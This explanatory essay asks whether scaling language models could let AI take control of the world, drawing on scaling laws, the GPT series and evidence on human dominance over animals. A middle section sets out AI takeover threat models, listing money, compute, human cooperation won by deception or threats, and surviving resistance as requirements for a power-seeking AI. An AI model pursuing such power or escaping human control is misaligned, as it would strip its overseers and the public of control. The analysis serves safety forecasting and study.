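# Could scaling up language models be enough for AI to take control of the world?

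## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program trained first to predict text and then to answer questions, reason through problems and carry out tasks on a computer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Over the past decade, developers have made AI more capable mainly by making training runs larger. Some researchers expect that continuing to do this will produce systems able to outcompete humans for control of the world. Others think AI would first need something else, such as a new way of learning or experience of the physical world. In this dispute, "scale", "ingredient" and "control" each have several meanings, and an argument that holds for one meaning of a word can fail for another.

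### How developers make a large language model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to units in the next layer. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight or parameter, and the network stores what it has learned in these weights. Most leading models use a 2017 design called the transformer, which has an attention mechanism that picks out the parts of a text that matter most for predicting the next word.

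The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect text and other data and filter out duplicates and harmful material. Pretraining comes next and is the broadest and most expensive stage. The network takes in a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error slightly. This repeats for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks.

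Post-training makes the base model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they have it attempt tasks and reward the successful attempts. The reward may come from people's judgements of the answers or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check. Developers then connect the model to other software, such as a memory, a web browser or a command line. An agent is a model that uses such tools to pursue a task over many steps.

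Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September 2026, describes the same sequence, with pretraining on public web pages, other datasets and text from earlier models, followed by post-training. The method has stayed recognisable for years while the models, their training data and the computation used have grown, which is roughly what people mean by scaling. Researchers call the computation "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

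Algorithmic progress means better methods that give the same ability for less compute. Companies pursue it while they scale, so a new model beating last year's doesn't by itself show whether scale or better methods caused the improvement. GPT-3 is a fairly clear example of improvement from scale. Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes it as an already obsolete design from early 2018, trained in the simplest way available, with 117 times as many parameters as its predecessor.

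### Training runs, thinking time and copies

Compute can be used in three ways. One is a larger training run, which changes the model's weights and so benefits every later use of the model.

A model can also use more compute while it works on a task. This inference compute gives it thinking time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground. A model that answered straight away said "sugar cube". A reasoning model first wrote out a chain of thought, checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. Developers now offer thinking time as an adjustable setting. When Cursor, which makes software for programmers, ran Fable 5.1 on its own coding tasks, the model scored 68.0% at medium effort and 73.4% at maximum effort, with the same weights both times.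 Thinking time is not wholly separate from training, though, because developers have to train a model to use it well.

Finally, compute can be used to run more copies of a model. Once training ends, the weights are a file, and whoever holds the file can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Anthropic had Fable 5.1 rebuild existing programs from their compiled form and documentation, either alone or as a team of five agents that could message one another. The team passed 60% of the hidden tests in half the working time a single agent needed, but at a higher cost. Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that this is typical, and that adding agents increases speed much more than it increases the ability to solve harder problems.

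People who disagree about whether scaling "still works" may mean different things by "scaling". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from bigger models, more data and longer pretraining. Someone who uses "scaling" to mean only pretraining could conclude from this that scaling has become less important.

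### What "crucial ingredient" can mean

On the strictest reading, the direct route, scale alone is enough, and training a large enough network on enough data produces a model able to take control. This reading rests on what Branwen calls the strong scaling hypothesis, which says that, given a design that scales, ever more sophisticated behaviour emerges because it is the easiest way for the network to do well on all its data. Branwen contrasts this with a weak scaling hypothesis, which the essay attributes to DeepMind as of 2020. On the weak hypothesis, researchers still have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece, and can scale each piece only after they find it.

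The question can also be read more loosely, as whether a bigger model would be enough when combined with reinforcement learning, tools, memory and software for running teams of agents, all of which already exist. On this reading, nothing new has to be invented, but a bigger base model would not be enough without the other parts.

The remaining possibility, the indirect route, is that scaling produces models good enough at AI research to discover whatever else is missing. People often tie this route to an intelligence explosion, in which the smarter AI gets, the faster it can make itself smarter. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) traces this idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. The indirect route doesn't strictly need an explosion, because if only one or two ideas are missing, progress could slow down once the models had found them.

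The answer can depend heavily on which meaning is chosen. Transformer's 2026 article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as seeing a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing on the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities. If they are missing, and control depends on them, the direct route fails. The indirect route, in which models find the missing ideas, remains open unless the gap that keeps models from general intelligence also keeps them from finding those ideas. Much of the disagreement about missing ingredients is about whether it does.

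### What control of the world would take

*Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) describes a world under AI control as one whose future depends primarily on what the AI systems do, with humans unable to shut them down. More generally, control of the world is the ability to determine what happens on a global scale even when humans oppose it. This is a stricter condition than "loss of control", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses for AI that operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. A program that spread across the internet and resisted every attempt to remove it would fit the report's description even if it had no power over world events.

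The older term is "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A member of an online reading group summed up his definition as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination (KatjaGrace, 2014, *Superintelligence 7*). The advantage is always relative to the opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a technology able to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy. Recent writers mostly apply the term to a country or company that leads in AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses it for a point at which the leader could hold its lead indefinitely. A government in that position would control the world through AI, and the AI itself would be in control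 only if it had goals of its own and took over from the government.

Baum takes from Bostrom six abilities that could give an AI such an advantage: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Baum warns that these abilities may be neither necessary nor sufficient, but finds it hard to imagine a takeover without significant strategizing, by which Baum means planning towards distant goals against intelligent opponents. An AI would also need resources to use its abilities. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists resources that an AI system seeking power would want, including money, computers, automated infrastructure, human labour and social influence. Together, the two lists suggest six requirements.

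- **Planning.** The system needs a workable picture of its own abilities and everyone else's, and a plan that survives contact with people who are trying to stop it.
- **Money.** It could earn or steal it, and money buys much of what follows.
- **Computers and energy.** More compute lets a system run more copies of itself, or run faster. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and take time to build, and data centres need electricity from grids that people operate.
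- **Human cooperation.** As long as people staff the factories and power stations, an AI system needs their work, whether it gets it by trade, persuasion, deception or threat. Each step of automation reduces this need.
- **Physical force.** *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligent AI would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined other states' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. An AI system acting for itself would face the same arsenals. It would have no cities to lose, but it would have data centres.
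- **Survival of resistance.** The position has to last while governments, companies and perhaps rival AI systems work to reverse it.

Some of these may substitute for others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question whether propaganda and persuasion could be enough without attacks or economic dominance. A system could also gain control without seizing everything. In the gradual kind of takeover Baum describes, people hand over the economy and its infrastructure piece by piece because automation is profitable.

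The required margin could be very large. In the same reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if its productivity rose a thousandfold, and would have only a modest share of world output if it rose ten-thousandfold. Another member, diegocaleiro, objected that a project doesn't need to outproduce the world if it can steal faster than the world grows, or if it picks the right small part of the world to dominate. Christiano answered that a rich firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with such theft, unless its abilities jumped quickly and surprised everyone.

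### The argument from scale in four premises

The case for the direct route fits into a short argument.

1. More compute in training lowers a model's prediction error.
2. Lower prediction error brings general ability.
3. General ability includes planning and strategy.
4. Enough planning and strategy beats human institutions.

If all four premises hold, then enough compute produces a model able to take control. Each premise needs its own evidence. If each had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all four are true would be about 41%.

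The claim that more compute lowers error is the easiest to measure, because error falls along regular curves called scaling laws. The GPT series is a test of this claim.

**Error and ability.** Branwen's essay explains why better next-word prediction could lead to other abilities by describing what a network learns as its error falls during training. The error is measured in bits per character, and fewer bits mean better predictions. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and space occurs lowers it to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. Below 3, the network has learned which words go together, so it gives "Washington" a higher probability after "Jefferson". At around 2 bits its sentences begin to make sense, and between 1 and 2 they sound human for a few lines.

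People doing the same task reach about 0.7 bits per character. The remaining gap is small, but it contains the hard cases. A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" scores less than 0.02 bits per character worse than one that always gets it right, though any reader would notice the mistakes. At still lower error rates, the remaining mistakes include ice cream that melts in a freezer, or a dead character who is alive ten sentences later. Branwen argues that by this point the model has exhausted simple statistical tricks, and only something like understanding can lower the error further.

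Branwen also gives reasons for doubt. Many methods can solve every problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. Prediction might require more text than exists, or networks might keep memorizing facts without ever learning the deeper regularities. The GPT series is also relevant to this premise, but reasoning models complicate it because part of their ability comes from reinforcement learning and longer thinking. The builders of rival designs deny that predicting text can supply everything intelligence needs.

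**Ability and strategy.** A model could predict what a general would write in a dispatch and still be unable to run a military campaign. Reasoning models show how far language models can plan when their answers can be checked. OpenAI's 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, shows that a very large number of agents can complete a long and difficult project. Neither example involves an opponent, but the two 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked real systems do.

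**Strategy and institutions.** Bostrom argues that humans dominate other animals because of slightly expanded mental faculties, so substantially greater intelligence should bring extreme power. A participant in *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's next session, questioned this step, arguing that the human advantage comes through cultural transmission, which might depend more on particular skills for storing and communicating information than on general intelligence. The rise of humans over other apes is therefore the historical test of Bostrom's premise. But it differs in kind from an AI takeover, because other apes had no armies, courts or companies to use against humans. In the 2026 attacks, agents faced real organisations, though on a small scale. Christiano's takeover scenario describes how control might pass from human institutions to AI.

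On the indirect route, scaled models need only be good enough at AI research to build a successor with the general ability, including strategy, to win, rather than have that ability themselves. Anthropic's work on automated research is the nearest thing to a test of whether they can. The argument must still show that being good at strategy would enable an AI to beat human institutions.

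## How humans came to dominate other animals

Humans are the only known species to have gained control over the others mainly by thinking. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet the survival of wild chimpanzees now depends on what people decide about forests, roads and hunting. One explanation is that humans have bigger brains, which suggests that bigger AI models might gain power in the same way. The other is culture, the knowledge and skills that people learn from one another and pass on. Which explanation is right matters for language models, because developers can keep making the models bigger but have already trained them on much of what humanity has written down.

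### A larger primate brain

Much of the evidence on brain size comes from the Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, whose laboratory counts the cells in whole brains. Her main finding, described in MIRI's interview *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014), is that the human brain has an ordinary cellular make-up for a primate and is unusual only in its total number of neurons, about 86 billion. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* adds that the human brain has the mass expected for its number of neurons, and the usual primate balance between the cerebral cortex (the folded outer layer) and the rest of the brain.

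The human lead looks bigger or smaller depending on which neurons one counts. The whole-brain figures below come from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*. The cortex figures come from *The uniqueness of the human brain* for humans and from *The elephant brain in numbers* for the other animals.

| Animal | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
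| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | about 8 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | about 9 billion |
| African elephant | 251 billion | 5.6 billion |

Humans have three times as many neurons as chimpanzees overall, but only twice as many in the cortex. Elephants have far more neurons overall than either species, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. People who attribute human dominance to brain size can reasonably argue that the number of neurons in the cortex is what matters, though part of the appeal of that measure is that it ranks humans first.

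Brain design matters too. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) is partly a debate between an invented believer in scaling and an invented sceptic. The believer points out that rodent brains scale badly. A rodent species with a relatively large brain has far fewer neurons than its brain mass would suggest. Primates happened to have a brain design that could grow, and the believer compares it to the transformer, which improves more with scale than older neural networks did.

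A threefold increase is small by the standards of AI. GPT-3's increase in parameters over GPT-2 was far larger, yet it didn't make the model dominant. Parameters and neurons are different units, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that tripling a network's size brings great power only in special circumstances. The culture explanation is an attempt to identify those circumstances for humans.

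### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested the two explanations against each other. If a bigger brain makes humans better at thinking in general, young children should do better than apes on every kind of task. If humans are specially adapted to learn from others, children should be ahead only on social tasks at first, and pull ahead on the rest later as they learn from adults.

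The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in an Indonesian care centre and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each worked through the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that would work. In the social tasks, the subject had to follow someone's gaze, understand a pointing gesture or copy a solution after watching it.

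Children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right on the physical tasks, and orangutans about 59%. Chimpanzees beat the children at using a stick to reach a reward. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes 33% to 36%. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that early social skills act as a "bootstrap" for the rest of human thinking, and that a child raised outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

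This comparison has limits. The experimenter was always a human, so the apes had to read the signals of another species. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains had years left to grow, so any advantage of a bigger brain in physical reasoning might appear only later. The tests may also be too coarse. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. If tests can't distinguish a raven from a chimpanzee, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that they reason equally well about the physical world. The social gap is harder to dismiss, because it was large and appeared in all three kinds of social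 skill tested.

### What Tasmania lost

If human power comes from accumulated knowledge, people with modern brains should lose abilities when they lose contact with others who have those abilities. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks this happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) reports that about 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived, with a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes.

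The islanders' ancestors had more tools. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none after about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear at around the same time, although one archaeologist argues that they came from the stomachs of butchered seals and that the islanders may never have fished. The climate doesn't seem to explain the losses. The people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, had a colder climate, yet they had bows, fishing nets, several kinds of barbed spear and a 14-step method for making bone-tipped arrows. There were at least twice as many of them as there were islanders, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

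Henrich explains the pattern with a simple model. In each generation, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in a pool of N people. Copies typically fall short of the original by an amount α. They also vary, by an amount β, so a few lucky learners end up better than the person they copied. The average skill then changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where 0.577 is a mathematical constant and ln N is the natural logarithm of N. The first term is what imperfect copying loses. The second is what the group gains by having many people to choose the best from. Skill grows only if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is five times β, which describes a fairly easy skill, a pool of 84 people is enough. If α is eight times β, it takes about 1,700. Henrich puts the Tasmanian pool at roughly 800, so easy skills should have survived while hard ones decayed. This fits the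 finding that Tasmanian stone tools improved slightly while bone tools vanished.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject the model in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They point to simulations in which the link between population and skill disappears if learners copy the majority or only their own parents. If learners copy at random, the link holds only for some population sizes. Studies suggest that people in small-scale societies learn mostly from their parents. The critics add that a shrinking group could practise more, or could keep its nets and put up with catching fewer fish.

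Henrich had already answered a similar complaint in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006), which points out that his original paper let some learners copy the best person and the rest copy a parent. This mix slows change but doesn't alter the minimum pool. The two sides' results are compatible, since the effect of population vanishes only if nobody seeks out especially skilled teachers. The remaining question is how people in such societies learned, and the evidence on that favours the critics. Tasmania is therefore much stronger evidence that a modern brain doesn't guarantee complex technology than that population size determines how complex technology becomes.

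### Neanderthals and the long wait for farming

The size explanation doesn't easily account for Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large as those of living people. They made tools, used fire and hunted big animals, but they died out about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into their lands. A difference in the brain may still have been responsible, since skull volume doesn't show how many neurons a brain had or how they were connected, but it would have been a difference in design rather than size. The usual cultural explanation is that Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups, which relies on the same disputed effect of population as the Tasmanian case.

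Timing is also a problem for explanations based on brain size. Human brains reached roughly their present size about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. A slow build-up of knowledge explains this delay better than brain size does. However, farming began separately in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that the climate had also delayed it. Farming may also be the wrong milestone for dominance over other animals. By the time it began, humans had reached every continent except Antarctica, and many of the largest animals of Australia and the Americas had died out, with hunting a likely but disputed cause.

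*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, combines the two explanations, drawing on experiments by Lewis and Laland. If learners copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, it passes through about ten people before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through about twenty. A slightly better brain could therefore double how long knowledge lasts, and a modest increase in brain size could have a huge effect if it lets a species start to learn faster than it forgets.

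### Yudkowsky and Christiano on chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, draws a stronger conclusion from the same history. In a written debate over whether AI will become powerful suddenly or gradually (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what he calls human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the world. Natural selection had time to add only a few genes. The brain it produced was good for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but it could also build nuclear power stations. Yudkowsky concludes that there must be designs for a mind where a small change brings abilities in a great many areas at once, and that AI developers could stumble on one.

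This is only partly an argument for scale. Yudkowsky imagines adding some capacity for reflection to a chimpanzee's perception, memory and concepts, and only then running a version a hundred times larger on more chips. He also called the generality of GPT-3 "weirdly shallow". On his account, a missing ingredient has to be added before scaling, so the direct route would fail unless training a larger model happens to supply that ingredient.

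Christiano (2018) had already replied to this kind of inference in *Takeoff speeds*, arguing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or passing on culture. Evolution doesn't favor traits because they will help distant descendants, and it acts on individuals, who gain little from teaching others even when the group gains enormously. A simple change that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. AI developers constantly look for useful abilities, so they should find such changes early, in weak systems, and progress should be smoother.

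Yudkowsky accepts that the path should look "at least somewhat different" when developers aim for generality. But he calls the rest an argument from ignorance, because showing that evolution worked differently doesn't show that AI will progress smoothly. Ngo takes a middle position. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that people will keep pursuing every simple, powerful change to AI. For example, the field neglected neural networks for years after the book *Perceptrons* criticized them. Developers also train on what they can measure and hope that other skills follow, as they did when GPT-3 learned to predict text. An ability that nobody was aiming for could therefore still improve suddenly.

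Christiano's reply weakens the case for a sudden leap, but it doesn't settle whether AI could end up as far ahead of humans as humans are of chimpanzees. The speed of progress still affects whether AI could take control, because gradual progress gives governments and rival companies time to build comparable systems.

### What this implies for language models

If humans came to dominate other animals mainly because of their larger brains, larger language models should keep improving in all areas, and nothing special should happen when they reach human level. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that the brains of other apes stopped growing because they ran short of energy, a limit that human ancestors somehow overcame. Data centres also have limited energy, but far more than an ape can get from food.

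If humans came to dominate other animals mainly through culture, language models already have that benefit, because pretraining gives them in months what took people thousands of generations to collect. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues on these grounds against expecting a sudden jump in AI abilities like the human one. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it is lost when they die. Human progress took off when people began to save more of that learning than they lost. AI training has no similar gain to make, since each example adjusts the same lasting set of weights. The objection is that models in use do lose what they work out during a task, unless someone saves it or trains on it. Builders of rival designs often complain about this lack of continuous learning.

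Henrich's model also gives a rough idea of what copying could add. A perfect copy has α and β of zero, so a million identical agents doing identical things would preserve knowledge without adding to it. Progress needs varied attempts and a way to pick out the best. Even if nothing is lost in copying, increasing the number of varied learners, N, from a thousand to a million less than doubles the gain in each round, because the gain grows with the logarithm of N. The formula describes people learning crafts, and OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is a more direct test of what thousands of copies can do.

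If culture explains how humans came to dominate other animals, the precedent is less alarming as a guide to whether AI could take control of the world. Chimpanzees couldn't learn to make spears by watching people, but people can study and use an AI system's discoveries, at least as long as they can understand them. A model trained on human writing also starts with roughly the same knowledge as its human opponents. To gain an advantage like the one humans have over chimpanzees, AI systems would have to build up knowledge among themselves faster than people could learn it, or else keep it secret.

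## The GPT series: what larger training runs bought

A language model learns what it knows of human culture in pretraining, and OpenAI's GPT series is the longest public test of what more pretraining achieves. Each model was designed much like its predecessor but trained with far more compute. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI. According to its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI raised the compute about a hundredfold with each earlier whole number in the name, but not with GPT-5.

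| Model | Year | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | about 10²¹ | Readable paragraphs, rough summaries |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ | Picking up a task from a few examples |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | unpublished | about 2 × 10²⁵ | Passing professional exams |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | unpublished | perhaps 2 × 10²⁶ | Wider factual knowledge |

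Most of the compute figures are estimates. For GPT-4, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that the training run used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. That comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the chips ran at a third of their top speed. The GPT-4.5 figure is a guess based on the model's name. It assumes that each whole version number represents a hundredfold increase in compute, which makes half a step a tenfold increase.

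### Why OpenAI bet on size

*AI's Scale* (MacKenzie, 2026) traces the bet on scale to 2012, when three researchers in Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in an image-recognition contest. It ran on two graphics chips in a bedroom, and its error rate was 40% lower than the best conventional rival's. One of the three, Geoffrey Hinton, had spent years wondering which algorithm neural networks lacked, but later said the problem had mainly been "a question of scale".

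Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a general rule from this kind of experience in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, and this helped for a while. Then general methods that could use more computation overtook those programs in speech recognition, chess, Go and computer vision. Beren, a machine-learning researcher who blogs about training large models, explains why this would happen. A small model can't capture all the structure in its data, so a hand-built assumption helps by reducing how much it has to learn. But no such assumption fits real data exactly, and once compute is plentiful, the poor fit hurts the model's performance more than the assumption helps it.

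In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that next-word prediction improved smoothly as they increased model size, data and compute. They saw no sign of the trend bending at the largest scales they tested. GPT-3 followed in May, and Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* used its results to argue for the strong scaling hypothesis. Branwen had expected the curves to bend before models reached 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 was nearly twice that size and still followed the trend.

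### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

GPT-2 could write a readable page and produce a rough summary. GPT-3 could continue the pattern of a few worked examples in its prompt, which let it do arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams and solve analogy questions from American college entrance tests. Its weights didn't change while it did this, and OpenAI had not trained it separately on any of these tasks.

Branwen's explanation is that memorizing is the easier way to predict sums early in training, because a network can probably memorize tens of thousands of them in the space that a general method of addition would take up. But internet text contains more sums than any network can memorize, and eventually the general method predicts better for its size. In the same way, training on thousands of kinds of task favours a network that can infer from the context which task it is facing. GPT-2 was apparently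 too small for this, or OpenAI had not trained it for long enough. It was also trained on much less text than GPT-3, about 9 billion tokens of web pages against 300 billion, so the differences between them reflect the size of the whole training run, not just the size of the network.

GPT-4 is harder to interpret because OpenAI kept its design secret. The company did report that GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored in about the bottom tenth, and that the exam results seemed to come mainly from pretraining. It also reported that, soon after training began, it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The first premise in the argument from scale, that more compute lowers error, has the best evidence of the four.

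### What a hundredfold increase does to the error

Kaplan's team had also recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Most companies followed this advice and trained ever larger models on about 300 billion tokens.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that this was a mistake. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the difference from Kaplan's results to the schedule developers use to shrink the adjustments to a network's weights as training goes on. Kaplan's team used the same schedule length for every run, which made the results for shorter training look worse than they should have. To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues built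 Chinchilla, which used the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on a broad exam-style test, and it also beat GPT-3.

They summarized their runs in a formula for the error:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average error per token. If a model assigns probability p to the correct next token, its error on that token is −ln p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra error from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited training text. Together, these two terms are the reducible error. A, B, α and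 β are constants fitted to the runs, and α and β determine how quickly the two terms shrink as N and D grow.

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so total compute is roughly 6ND. (For GPT-3, 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion gives 3 × 10²³, which matches the table.) A hundredfold increase in compute therefore pays for ten times the parameters and ten times the text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Starting from Chinchilla, they give:

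| | Chinchilla | With 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens, D | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Compute, 6ND | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Error from limited size | 0.0835 | 0.0382 |
| Error from limited text | 0.1632 | 0.0856 |
| Reducible error | 0.2467 | 0.1238 |
| Total error, L | 1.94 | 1.81 |

The reducible error halves, but the total error falls by only about 6%. The probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%, and a perfect predictor would reach 18.5%. Halving the reducible error again would take roughly another hundredfold increase.

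The constants turned out to be inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a graph and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported margins of error so narrow that they would have needed about 600,000 training runs, but they had done fewer than 500. Their fitting software had also stopped too early, and rounding β to 0.28 had made the fit worse. The revised constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these, the reducible error in the example falls from 0.157 to 0.069, so it starts lower than under the original constants and shrinks slightly faster. The practical advice held up better than the constants, since the corrected formula gives an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which is what Hoffmann and colleagues had used for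 Chinchilla.

### Why the error doesn't reveal the abilities

The formula predicts an average over all kinds of text, which can barely change when a model gains an important ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on long arithmetic, and mastering it lowers the error on those tokens by 5. The average then falls by 0.0005, while the whole hundredfold step lowers it by 0.12. Nobody could tell from such a curve that a model had learned arithmetic, just as nobody predicted GPT-3's ability to learn from examples using Kaplan's curve.

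Beren adds that a model learns what is in its data, which may not be what its developers want. A model trained on ordinary web text will learn forum slang and celebrity gossip long before advanced mathematics, and as models grow, getting better at predicting the internet improves their mathematics less and less. This order has little to do with how hard people find each subject. A good model often predicts a mathematical proof more easily than a blog, because a proof follows from what came before and a blogger may go off on a tangent. Developers can get a model to learn a rare ability sooner by adding more examples of it to the training text. Beren thinks this is largely why small recent models beat huge ones from a few years ago.

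This weakens the inference that a model with low prediction error will be good at strategy. Few documents record a long contest against capable opponents along with the reasoning behind each move, so that kind of planning may be among the last things models learn from web text. It might still appear at some scale, as learning from examples did, but the scaling laws don't predict at what scale.

### GPT-4.5 and the pause of 2025

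OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-4.5 did better on factual questions. OpenAI reported that it answered 62.5% correctly on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, the main version of GPT-4 at the time. Hoffmann's formula gave some reason to expect a modest improvement, because a tenfold increase from Chinchilla's scale cuts the reducible error by only about 30%.

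Developers also found a cheaper way to improve their models. They had been spending about a hundred times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. From late 2024, new kinds of reinforcement learning made post-training much more productive, and Epoch AI estimates that they allowed a company to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's rough illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training matched $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old post-training. OpenAI built GPT-5 this way, probably with less compute than GPT-4.5. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that the company used GPT-4o as the base for all its flagship models over 18 months, so post-training alone drove the gains of that period. Epoch AI found dramatic benchmark improvements from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as it had from GPT-3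 to GPT-4.

Limited chip supply explains much of the pause that headlines took as proof that scaling was dead. Training a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have taken over 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips in early 2025 and would have needed around half of them for three months, while customers were using many of the same chips.

xAI's Grok 4 is more awkward for believers in scale. It was the largest known training run of its time, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result without the algorithmic improvements its rivals had made.

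### How much of the gain was scale

If a rival with better methods can match a larger run, some of the progress credited to scale must have come from methods. The usual way to estimate each share is to compare the growth rates of compute and algorithmic progress. Epoch AI estimates that the compute in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of algorithmic progress, ranging from roughly threefold to fourfold a year. At the threefold rate, scale would account for about 60% of the combined growth, measured in logarithms because the two rates multiply.

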